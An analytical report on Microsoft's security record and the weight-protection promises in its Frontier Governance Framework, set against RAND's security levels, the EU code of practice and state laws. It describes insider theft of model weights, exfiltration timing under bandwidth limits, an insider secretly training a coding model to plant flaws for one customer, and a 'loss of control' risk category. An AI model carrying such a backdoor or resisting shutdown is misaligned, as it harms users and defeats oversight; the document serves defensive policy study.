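# Microsoft's security record and its claims about protecting access to its AI models

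## Microsoft's AI models, who can reach them, and why its security record matters

Microsoft is an American software and cloud-computing company whose products include Windows, the Azure cloud and the Exchange Online email service. It also develops its own large AI models through a division named Microsoft AI, or MAI. Its policy for the most capable of these models is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in February 2025 and revised a year later. Most of the document is about testing models for dangerous abilities, but a few sentences cover who may access the models and how the company protects them.

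Microsoft, which wrote those sentences, has a troubled security record. In 2023 a China-linked espionage group used forged credentials to get into email accounts that Microsoft hosted, including some belonging to US officials, and in 2024 a US government review described Microsoft's security culture as "inadequate". By then Microsoft had begun a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, which it expanded after the review. Readers have to decide how much the intrusion and the repairs since then should affect their trust in the framework.

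### Weights, and three kinds of access to them

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and nearly all of a model's expense (the chips, the electricity, the months of engineering) goes into producing them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model, reports 962 billion weights in the underlying network. At one or two bytes each, they make a file of one to two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

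In security, an insider is a person with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, who could misuse it or whose account someone else could take over. The risk of account takeover matters a good deal for Microsoft. An outsider who controls an engineer's account looks like the engineer to the computer systems. An insider's account may allow copying the model's weights, changing them, or only using the model.

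The most familiar danger is that someone with permission to read the weight files copies them elsewhere, which they can do unless something stops the transfer. Running a stolen model of this size takes a rack of expensive chips, so the likely buyer is a state, a rival firm or a well-funded criminal group. For any of these, bribing or deceiving an employee may be the easiest way in. The loss is permanent because a developer can close a customer's account but cannot recall a copied file. The new owner can then train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it without logs.

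An insider with permission to write to the model's files could also harm its users without stealing the model. They might secretly add a round of training that teaches a coding model to leave a certain flaw in the software it writes for one customer, and to behave normally for everyone else. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because testers can try only so many inputs and the tamperer chooses the trigger. Altering the training data could have the same effect before any finished weights exist. Colleagues might mistake the tampering for routine work, since training teams change weights all the time.

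Using a model requires neither permission. Customers put questions to models every day without being able to open the weight files. Employees can do the same, but the model they use may be unreleased or lack the usual restrictions. Microsoft AI's (MAI's) training method shows how such versions come about. By the company's account, it first built a base model, which only predicts text. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, to make three specialists: one for science and mathematics, one for coding and the use of software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined the three. Until then, the company had a coding specialist that was separate from the helpfulness and safety specialist and may have had fewer restrictions.

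Private use is a worry because a few authorised people, perhaps senior ones, could use a system stronger than anything available outside the company for their own ends. They might have it search for software flaws to exploit, trade on what it finds, or seek political advantage over people who have no comparable tool. Encrypting the weights does not prevent this, and neither does limiting access to a short list of people if those people are the ones misusing the system. Shortening the list makes theft less likely, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice misuse.

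### Microsoft's own models in late 2026

Microsoft hosts models from OpenAI and other companies on Azure, but it wrote the framework for models it develops itself and outside models it retrains very heavily.

Microsoft's own line of AI models grew quickly during 2026. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026), by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced seven in-house models on 2 June and described plans for a "superintelligence lab". The most prominent of the seven was MAI-Thinking-1, a model for mathematics, science and programming. It is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters, or weights, on any given piece of text. At launch it was in private preview, and customers had to ask for early access, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*. By July, Microsoft was moving some features of its apps from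 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026).

Seven more models followed on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presents them mainly as cheap alternatives to rivals' products. They include MAI Code 2, the faster MAI Code 2 Flash, the image generator MAI Image 2.7, and MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which Microsoft offers for defending large bodies of code. Microsoft says MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task. A model that helps defenders find security flaws could presumably help attackers find them too, so even a small, inexpensive model can be worth restricting. MAI-Thinking-1 remained the reasoning model on the company's website.

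MAI-Base-2, which customers cannot yet use, is the Microsoft model that matters most for questions of access. In October Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training the model, which is the foundation for its next generation of models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time, and pre-training took 38 days in August and September on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* reported that on 24 November the model was still going through reinforcement learning, using a system that Microsoft built for runs of weeks or months across thousands of chips. During this training, only people inside the company, or people it has let in, can use the model. Some people must have access,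 because hardware fails during runs of that length and somebody has to be able to get in and repair the runs.

*Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Suleyman gave MAI-Base-2's score as 0.819 on OpenAI's own test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, and placed the model "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6 by then, and Microsoft compares its new products with that generation in its November announcement. MAI-Base-2 therefore seems to be a little behind the frontier, but that is still close enough to make its weights worth stealing.

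Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is another measure of scale, and Microsoft has published enough to estimate it. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. MAI-Base-1, the network underneath MAI-Thinking-1, has 34.7 billion active parameters, and Microsoft AI trained it on 33.55 trillion tokens in total. The formula gives about 7 × 10^24 operations, before any reinforcement learning.

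The training compute for MAI-Base-2 can be estimated more roughly from its hardware. Sixteen thousand chips running for 38 days make about 5.3 × 10^10 chip-seconds. A GB200 chip can perform at most around 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the maximum is about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Real training runs reach only a fraction of the maximum. Le Monde Informatique reported that Microsoft's engineers raised that fraction from 24% to 35% for the model's expert layers. If the whole run fell in that range, the total would be between 3 and 5 × 10^25 operations. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could push it higher.

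In the framework, Microsoft promises a first round of screening for any model that falls under certain laws, including the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. By these estimates, MAI-Base-1 was somewhat below that threshold before reinforcement learning, and MAI-Base-2 is well above it.

### Keys, tokens and permissions

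Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on a cluster it operates within Azure, so it is responsible for protecting its own models as well as the email of governments and businesses. Access to both depends on a few mechanisms, each of which has a counterpart in a hotel with electronic locks.

A hotel guest's key card is like an authentication token, a signed digital pass that identifies a user to a service and shows what they may open. The door lock checks only that the hotel's own encoding machine wrote the card, without contacting the front desk each time. The secret inside that machine corresponds to a signing key, the cryptographic key an identity system uses to mark its tokens as genuine. A thief who steals one guest's card can enter one room until the card expires, but a thief who copies the machine's secret can make a working card for any room in any guest's name. Something similar happened to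 Microsoft's email customers in 2023.

An access control list is like a list of whose cards open a particular hotel door. These lists usually become outdated because people change jobs and nobody removes their names. Just-in-time access lets people in only when they need it. A hotel plumber, for example, might get a card for room 412 from two o'clock to three and have no card for the rest of the week, so a thief who robs the plumber on any other day gets no card. The two-person rule requires two people to act together, as when a strongroom opens only if the manager and the cashier both turn a key.

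For model weights, the access control list would name the engineers who can read or change the files. Just-in-time access would give one of them an hour to restart a stalled training run, and a two-person rule would require a second engineer to approve any copy that leaves the cluster. A forged token alone can defeat the list, because the forger can impersonate someone on it. The two-person rule is probably the most effective of the three against a trusted person acting in bad faith, but it fails if both people are in on the plan, and it covers only the actions the company applies it to. For example, a company might require two approvals to copy a model but none to query it.

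### From the 2021 compromise to July 2026

The main events run as follows.

- 2021: An intruder took over a Microsoft engineer's corporate account. Microsoft later attributed this to Storm-0558, its name for a China-linked espionage group.
- May and June 2023: Storm-0558 used forged authentication tokens to read Exchange Online mail. The US State Department noticed the intrusion in June and alerted Microsoft, which made it public in July.
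- November 2023: Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative.
- April 2024: The US Department of Homeland Security released the report of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts.
- February 2025: Microsoft published the first version of the Frontier Governance Framework.
- February 2026: Microsoft revised the framework.
- June 2026: Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1.
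- July 2026: Microsoft issued a progress report on the initiative.

The Board traced the 2023 intrusion to operational and strategic decisions, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident*, a notice from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. That makes the Board's report relevant well beyond email, because a company can replace a stolen key in a day and still keep making decisions the same way. But the Board was reviewing an email service, and it finished two years before MAI-Thinking-1 appeared. It did not examine who could reach the weights of an AI model.

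Nobody outside Microsoft can easily examine that now. The company has a fair reason to keep the details private, since attackers could use a published list of the people who can open the weight files to choose whom to bribe, threaten or deceive. The framework provides for internal audit and board oversight, but customers, foreign regulators and ordinary citizens cannot observe either. They can check how precise Microsoft's promises are and compare them with what outside standards and laws require. They can also study how the company's defences failed before and whether independent findings support its account of the repairs. How much can this evidence tell them about controls they will never see?

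## What the Frontier Governance Framework says about access and weights

Microsoft covers model security on one page of the fifteen-page framework and adds a sentence about unreleased weights three pages later. It calls security the framework's "first priority". A model's level of protection depends on its results in a series of tests, so the security page is hard to understand without knowing about them.

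### From the first test to a security tier

Microsoft begins testing with what it calls a leading indicator assessment, a set of benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, advanced software engineering, and autonomy (which includes planning and the use of tools). Microsoft treats these as precursors of dangerous abilities, presumably because a model that plans and programs badly would be little help in a cyberattack. It picks benchmarks on which even the best models typically score below 70%. It runs the assessment during and after pre-training, after the later stages of training, and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months.

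A model has to take these tests if it falls under the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU's AI Act and newer statutes in California and New York. Microsoft also tests models that it retrains using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Any model that "triggers" the assessment gets "robust baseline security protection". Read literally, this means that every model that has to take the tests gets the protection, whatever its results. The promise is therefore fairly broad, but Microsoft never defines the baseline. It could mean a short access list and constant monitoring, or just the company's ordinary security for any valuable file.

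A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the first tests goes on to a deeper capability assessment, in which Microsoft tests it directly for dangerous abilities. Testers try to get the model to perform as well as it can, for instance by giving it extra training on the task or connecting it to useful tools. Microsoft then gives the model a pre-mitigation score of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous ability. A high score for any one ability puts the model in the high security tier.

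"Pre-mitigation" means that Microsoft scores the model before it adds refusals and other safeguards. This is the right order for security decisions, because someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away.

The score may not be as free of safeguards as its name suggests. In the deeper assessment, Microsoft may also consider "system-level mitigations", which would include filters that screen a model's answers, and how much the model adds to tools that people already have, including models whose weights are public. Counting the public models is reasonable, since a thief gains little from stealing a model if similar ones are free to download. Counting the filters is harder to defend, because they run on Microsoft's servers and wouldn't restrict someone who had stolen the weights. If the filters lowered the score, the weights would get weaker protection than they need. The wording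 allows this, although Microsoft may never do it.

Microsoft has written thresholds for three dangerous abilities: offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2026 it added harmful manipulation and "loss of control", meaning that people could no longer reliably direct or shut down the model. It is still researching how to test for these two and has set no thresholds, so neither can yet move a model into a higher security tier.

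Microsoft requires extra security measures for high and critical models "prior to deployment", but the weights exist long before then, as those of MAI-Base-2 already do. Early testing helps because a worrying result during pre-training could lead to a high score well before release. But Microsoft sets no deadline for tightening security after such a result.

### What the high and critical tiers require

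For a model with a high score, Microsoft promises security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". The wording is ambiguous, but "most" probably applies to insiders as well as cybercrime groups, since no company can stop every insider. Microsoft does not mention foreign intelligence services in this sentence, so it could keep the promise and still fail to keep out a group like Storm-0558.

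Microsoft's examples of what it requires at this tier include "access control list hygiene", which means keeping an up-to-date list of who can open the weights. Microsoft does not say how often anyone checks the list.

The Frontier Governance Framework's most specific statement about people is that access to the weights of "the most capable models" is limited to core research and to safety and security teams. This should exclude sales staff, product managers and most of the company's engineers. But "core research" could mean twenty people or two thousand, and "the most capable models" could mean every model with a high score or only a few of them. It is also unclear whether Microsoft counts the engineers who repair broken training runs as core research or has them work through tools that never expose the weights.

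Another example is encryption, which makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key but does much less against insiders. Chips normally need decrypted weights to run the model, and people who work with the weights usually have accounts that can decrypt them. Microsoft says it applies encryption as one of several layers, so that the failure of one control does not expose everything.

The last example is red teaming, in which security specialists try to steal the weights as an attacker would. Microsoft says it will use outside specialists "where appropriate". Red teaming may be the most valuable item on the page, because it could show whether the other controls work. Microsoft does not commit to publishing the results, even as a pass or fail. The exercise as described covers only theft, so it might not reveal that an insider could alter a model or use it privately.

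At the critical tier, Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" but says security practices need further work and investment before they can protect such models effectively. The requirements "will likely include" hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logs, and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. Microsoft doesn't mention logs anywhere else on the security page.

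Limiting bandwidth makes a model's weights slower to steal. At one byte per weight, MAI-Base-2 would fill 2.8 terabytes. Someone could copy it out in about 37 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the only connection out carried 10 megabits a second, copying would take about 26 days, and somebody would have a good chance of noticing. (These speeds are illustrative, as Microsoft gives no figures.) Bandwidth limits slow down even a fully authorised insider, unless that person can carry the weights out on a drive. Unfortunately, Microsoft lists these limits only as a likely requirement for its top tier.

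Microsoft also says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. A pause would stop a model from becoming more capable or reaching customers, but Microsoft would still have to protect the weights it had already stored.

### Facts, promises and intentions

These statements differ in how firmly they bind Microsoft. Some describe what the company does now, others apply only if a model meets some condition, and a few describe only what it expects to do.

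| Microsoft's statement | Kind | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights "are encrypted" | Present fact | Whether this covers every model, and who controls the keys |
| Strong perimeter and access controls "are applied" | Present fact | Which controls |
| Unreleased weights: RAND's security levels serve as a benchmark | Present fact | Which level |
| Models that must take the first tests get baseline protection | Conditional promise | What the baseline is |
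| High-scoring models get protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats | Conditional promise | How Microsoft measures success, and by when |
| Only core research, safety and security teams reach the weights of the most capable models | Conditional promise | How many people, and which models |
| Red teams try to steal the weights of high-scoring models | Conditional promise | How often, and whether outsiders take part |
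| Critical-scoring models get the highest level of safeguards | Conditional promise | Almost everything |
| Hardened workstations, enhanced logs and bandwidth limits for critical models | Intention | Whether Microsoft will adopt them |
| Microsoft will keep applying security best practices "as relevant and appropriate" | Intention | Which practices, and who decides |

Microsoft's statements about its current practices are the easiest to hold it to, since each is either true today or not. But the sentences on encryption and access controls appear in a list of examples for high-scoring models, so a strict reader could take them as applying only to those models. Microsoft also says it will tailor security to each model's abilities and to how customers access the model. That is sensible engineering, but it makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken a promise.

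### One model with two scores

Suppose Microsoft trains a model large enough to fall under the EU's AI Act. The first tests show frontier capabilities, and the deeper assessment finds that the model can do software tasks that would take a person a few hours, but needs a human to step in when something complicated goes wrong. This matches Microsoft's description of medium autonomy. The model also scores low or medium for weapons and cyber operations.

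Microsoft may now deploy the model with appropriate safeguards. It has promised baseline protection for the weights but no specific measures. It has not committed to restricting them to particular teams or to testing their security by having people try to steal them. On a strict reading, it has not even promised to encrypt them.

Over the next few months, further reinforcement learning improves the model until it can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days and recover from complicated errors by itself. That meets the threshold for high autonomy, as would handling "the vast majority of coding tasks" at the level of human experts. Microsoft would have to test the model again to discover this. If the model is already deployed, significant retraining is one of the changes that should lead to a new deeper assessment. Otherwise, the routine first tests ought to detect the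 improvement.

Once the model scores high, the high-tier promises apply. A product manager who could open the weights before should lose that access, assuming the model is one of "the most capable models". Red teams should also try to steal the weights. A researcher on a core team may notice little difference, because Microsoft does not promise to make the researcher's access temporary, have a colleague approve each copy, or limit what the researcher may ask the model to do.

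Microsoft would have to bring the new model's risk back down to medium before releasing it, perhaps by restricting the tools the model can use. The stronger security should remain in place because it depends on the model's risk score before those restrictions.

To score critical for autonomy, a model would have to be able to fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of what human researchers cost. Such a model would be extremely valuable to a thief, and Microsoft has decided less about how to handle it than about any other case.

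### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2026 revision hardly changed Microsoft's account of its security measures. It removed most of the repetition from a passage that the first version printed twice, changed "industry practices" to "industry best practices", and made a few other small changes in wording. The high and critical tiers are the same in substance, and Microsoft still admits that security for critical models needs more work. In the year between the two versions, Microsoft evidently did not settle what the critical tier requires, or at least did not publish it.

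In 2025, Microsoft already listed a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute, among the best practices it draws on. The only real addition is that Microsoft now says it uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights and critical infrastructure. These levels are a five-step scale of how capable an attacker a developer can withstand. Microsoft does not name a level, so readers cannot tell from this statement how strong its protections are.

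Microsoft changed the rules for testing much more, and these affect security because a model's scores determine its tier. In 2025 a model had to take the first tests if its pre-training used more than 10^26 operations, or if Microsoft's teams were optimising it for frontier capabilities or otherwise expected it to have them. In 2026 Microsoft replaced both conditions with a requirement to test models covered by the frontier AI laws, and added the rule about heavy retraining. The new rule is stricter for large models. MAI-Base-2, by the rough estimate given earlier, falls below the old threshold but above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The new rule may be weaker for small models that turn out to be unusually capable, because Microsoft's own expectations about a model no longer count.

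In 2026 Microsoft also dropped its definition of "frontier capabilities" but kept the phrase, which decides whether a model gets the deeper assessment and therefore a score. A 2025 footnote had defined it as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six general abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. This was an odd test for security, because a model slightly behind its rivals would have gone without a score however dangerous the whole field had become. Microsoft can now give the deeper assessment to models that only match their rivals, which would be an improvement, but nobody outside the company can tell where it draws the line.

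Microsoft also no longer promises to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now promises to repeat it after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile". Repeating expensive tests on an unchanged model may be a waste, but a model can become more useful to an attacker without any change to its weights, as people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to tools. The first tests, which still run every six months, should catch some of this. The word "deployed" is a bigger concern, because Microsoft does not say whether a model that only its own employees use counts as deployed.

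Microsoft now reviews the framework itself at least every twelve months, instead of every six. But it also promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them. Previously, it said only that it would publish updates "where appropriate". It also added a round of initial tests after the later stages of training.

Other developers have revised their frameworks in similar ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored such documents before Microsoft's revision, found that some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification. It also found few specific commitments across the industry. The median developer scored 21% for risk treatment, which covers measures to reduce risk. Microsoft does give reasons in its change log, attributing the new timing of framework reviews to regulatory obligations and the new timing of the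 deeper assessments to "emerging industry standards", which it does not name.

Microsoft wrote in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published in September, that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". That is hard to reconcile with the new timing. Microsoft may still repeat the deeper assessment every six months without promising to. Otherwise, either it had already stopped while the old promise was in force, or its practice changed when the framework did. The report links to the February 2026 version of the framework, which still appears to be current.

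### What Microsoft leaves out, and what it has said elsewhere

The Frontier Governance Framework does not say how many people can open the weights of Microsoft's most capable models, whether the company logs each time they do, or who reads the logs. It does not mention a two-person rule, limit what employees may do with a model inside the company, or promise that an outside auditor will check any of Microsoft's access controls. It does require senior executives or their delegates to approve each deployment, but that approval covers releasing a model to others and does not settle who inside the company may copy or use it beforehand.

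Microsoft has disclosed more elsewhere, especially in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a questionnaire published by the OECD. Asked how it limits access to unreleased model weights, Microsoft replied that it keeps development separate from live services, gives people only the access their work requires, and uses just-in-time access. It said it also encrypts weights in storage and in transit and applies stricter controls to highly capable models.

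This largely settles the doubt about encryption, since Microsoft describes it as a general practice and adds further measures. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) used almost the same sentence but said that it encrypted weights "where applicable", a qualification it had dropped by 2025. Just-in-time access is an important addition because it limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account. The 2023 response did not mention it in connection with AI, although Microsoft did describe time-limited permission to enter its data centres.

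In answer to a question about insiders in the OECD questionnaire, Microsoft said that it has a dedicated insider threat team and that all its red team operations assume insider access, which would mean the mock attackers start from inside the company's defences. That is a stronger exercise than the one in the framework, where Microsoft says only that red teams simulate "relevant threat actors" trying to steal the weights.

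In both of the other documents, Microsoft says that it records requests for access and analyses them for anomalies, but this is in a passage about entering data centres. Records of those requests would not show an engineer copying weights over the network. Microsoft also says that it monitors its AI systems for internal and external threats, which could include recording who opens the weights, but it gives no details.

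Neither answer on weight security includes a headcount, a two-person rule or limits on internal use. Microsoft told the OECD that third parties assess its products against recognised information security standards, but it did not say whether those assessors look at how it stores the weights of unreleased models.

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft said it had improved how it handles access credentials and sensitive data in AI development, partly through identity controls and automated scanning. Stolen credentials are an obvious way to reach model weights, but Microsoft does not mention weights in that passage or say who can access them.

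The fuller statements in Microsoft's OECD answers are also less binding than the framework. Microsoft wrote them in April 2025, more than a year before it released MAI-Thinking-1, to describe its practices at the time. It could stop using just-in-time access for model weights without breaking any promise in the framework. Microsoft could fix this by moving a few sentences from the OECD answers into the framework.

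The need for secrecy explains only some of these omissions. A thief would learn little from hearing that copying the weights requires two approvals, or that fewer than a hundred people can open them. Microsoft could also say whether an outside firm audits its access controls and keep the findings private.

### The missing scores

Determining which security tier applies to a Microsoft model requires its pre-mitigation score. In the framework, Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, while taking care over dangerous and commercially sensitive information. The classification for MAI-Thinking-1 has been hard to find. Microsoft AI's model card contains no score and nothing on the security of the weights, and several of its fields, including the one for the acceptable use policy, read "The provider has not supplied this information". On safety, the card refers readers to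 the technical report, in which Microsoft (2026) describes internal safety benchmarks and continuous red teaming. The model's page in Microsoft's online catalogue lists its abilities and unsuitable uses, but has no score either.

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft names harmful content, misuse for cyberattacks and the risks of models that act as agents as the main concerns with MAI-Thinking-1, and says that it released the model more widely in August. But it does not rate the model there as low, medium, high or critical.

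There may be an innocent explanation. MAI-Thinking-1 may fall outside the laws that now determine which models Microsoft must test, since its pre-training used somewhat less computing power than the EU's threshold. Or the first tests may have found no frontier capabilities, in which case Microsoft would have had no score to publish. Medium seems a reasonable guess for its autonomy score. Microsoft reports that the model solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, which is hardly "the vast majority of coding tasks". But one benchmark is weak evidence, and this one doesn't measure the other dangerous abilities.

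Microsoft published much more about MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model released in July for finding and fixing security flaws. According to the model's card, Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), the company's red team tested the model on computers cut off from the internet for abilities such as writing malware and developing complete attacks. The team also tested it with more than a million conversations designed to get around its safeguards. An independent assessor then found no problems of critical severity. The assessor used "critical" to rate individual findings, whereas in the framework the word describes how dangerous the model's abilities are.

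The test results in the card are mixed. MDASH, Microsoft's system for scanning code, scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a test built from real software flaws, when the model did most of the work. Working alone, the model scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. The first result might suggest a high framework score for offensive cyber operations and the second a low one. The card doesn't give a framework score, so an outsider cannot tell which result Microsoft gave more weight.

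Microsoft restricts MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to MDASH customers it has individually reviewed and approved. The card does not specify which Microsoft employees can open the model's weights.

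## How the statements compare with outside standards and the law

In the framework, Microsoft itself cites RAND's report on protecting model weights, the EU's AI Act and two American state laws, so it is fair to compare the framework with them. RAND's report covers only theft of the weights. The EU and California rules also cover tampering, though more briefly, and California's law covers a company's own use of its models.

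### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) set out its scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, among them cracking passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, then put each defence at the lowest level where a company would need it. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

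| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A log of which accounts open the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a security review by outsiders |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Caps on the number of people with access; approval by more than one person |
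| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

Defences against insiders begin at SL3. The main aim is to let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. They might work through a few functions that the security team has checked, or run any code they like on a server that lets very little data out. RAND's examples include a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs only four bits per weight, since models compressed that far still work fairly well. At that size MAI-Base-2 would be about 1.4 terabytes, and one researcher would need more than a century to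 smuggle it out. If accounts were capped at fifty, as in another of RAND's examples, fifty researchers working together would need 28 months. They would need only seven months if a quarter of the weights were useful on their own, which RAND thinks possible for models of this type. For work that needs complete freedom, RAND suggests a guarded room with no network connection, where nobody may carry electronic storage in or out.

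RAND also caps the number of people with access at 100 for the servers with limited output, 50 for the isolated network, and 20 for copying the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and any change to sensitive code needs approval from two. Nobody should keep access permanently. The company should run background checks on all employees and screen those with access again every six months. Outside red teams should get an employee's credentials so they can test what an insider could do.

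These numbers are less certain than they appear. The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could skip several of the measures and still be secure if it had good substitutes.

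### Microsoft's high tier and SL3

For models with a high score, Microsoft aims to stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". RAND defines SL3 as a system that can probably stop "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". The two targets are nearly the same, probably deliberately, since Microsoft cites RAND's report.

Microsoft therefore does not promise that its security for the high tier would stop a state espionage group. Under RAND's definitions, that requires at least SL4, and Storm-0558, the China-linked group behind the 2023 email intrusion, would be among the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. SL3 seems a low target for some models in this tier. Under Microsoft's thresholds, a model can be rated high because it helps people of modest skill find new chains of software flaws and attack critical infrastructure. Foreign intelligence services would be interested in such a model, if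 only to avoid falling behind.

Microsoft also lists fewer measures than RAND does at SL3. Both include restricted access, several layers of defence and red teaming, but Microsoft does not mention two-person approval, a cap on the number of people with access, background checks or interfaces that prevent copying. Microsoft may do all of these things, since its list only gives examples. RAND expects a log of access to the weights even at SL1, while Microsoft mentions logs only for critical models. A company with Microsoft's experience almost certainly records who opens its most valuable files, so the framework is probably an incomplete guide to what Microsoft does.

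Microsoft expects to physically limit bandwidth for critical models, which resembles RAND's security level 4 (SL4), but it does not say which attackers it means to stop. The RAND benchmark for Microsoft's unreleased weights could be SL2 or SL4.

Reaching a high RAND level would still leave some insider risks open. RAND deliberately excluded model tampering and misuse of legitimate access from the report. Bandwidth limits also can't stop an employee from passing on some valuable methods in a short conversation, a risk that RAND's later paper on the theft of know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), points out.

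### The EU code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

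Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that Microsoft signed the code in July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the company as a signatory. The Commission has said that, for signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the code.

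The code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop (European Commission, 2025). These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the company expects. The code does not require a particular RAND level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had set SL3 as the minimum in an older sample framework, but it left that level out of its summary when it adapted the sample to the final code (METR, 2025).

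The code is much more specific about controls than about attackers. Under its security appendix, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, signatories should keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights and set up alerts for copying weights to devices they do not manage. They should use 256-bit encryption and decrypt the weights only into temporary memory. At least every six months, they should check which people and programs have access to the weights. They should limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface, and run background checks on anyone who has or might get permission to read or change them. They should also look for signs of tampering in the training data, a danger RAND left out.

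A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that serves the same purpose, and may phase them in as a model becomes more capable. The code has no two-person rule and no maximum number of people, so RAND's SL3 is stricter on both points.

Under the code, a regulator could also get detailed information. Before releasing a covered model, a signatory has to send the EU's AI Office a report that describes its Security Goal, all its security measures, and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The signatory must include reports from any outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The public gets only high-level summaries, which companies publish only when needed.

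Microsoft does not name any covered model in the framework. By the estimates given earlier, MAI-Base-2 is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the duties will probably apply once Microsoft releases it in Europe. It is less clear whether they apply to MAI-Thinking-1, because its pre-training fell somewhat short of the threshold. Later training would have had to add about 43% to exceed it.

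The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. Microsoft's models are somewhat behind the leading ones, and so are the best downloadable models. If a downloadable model became more capable than MAI-Base-2, Microsoft could stop following the code's security rules for MAI-Base-2.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which Microsoft far exceeds.

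Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The developer must also describe how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

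"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, through certain kinds of harm, such as help with a biological weapon. It probably wouldn't cover an executive secretly using an unreleased model to trade shares or gain political influence.

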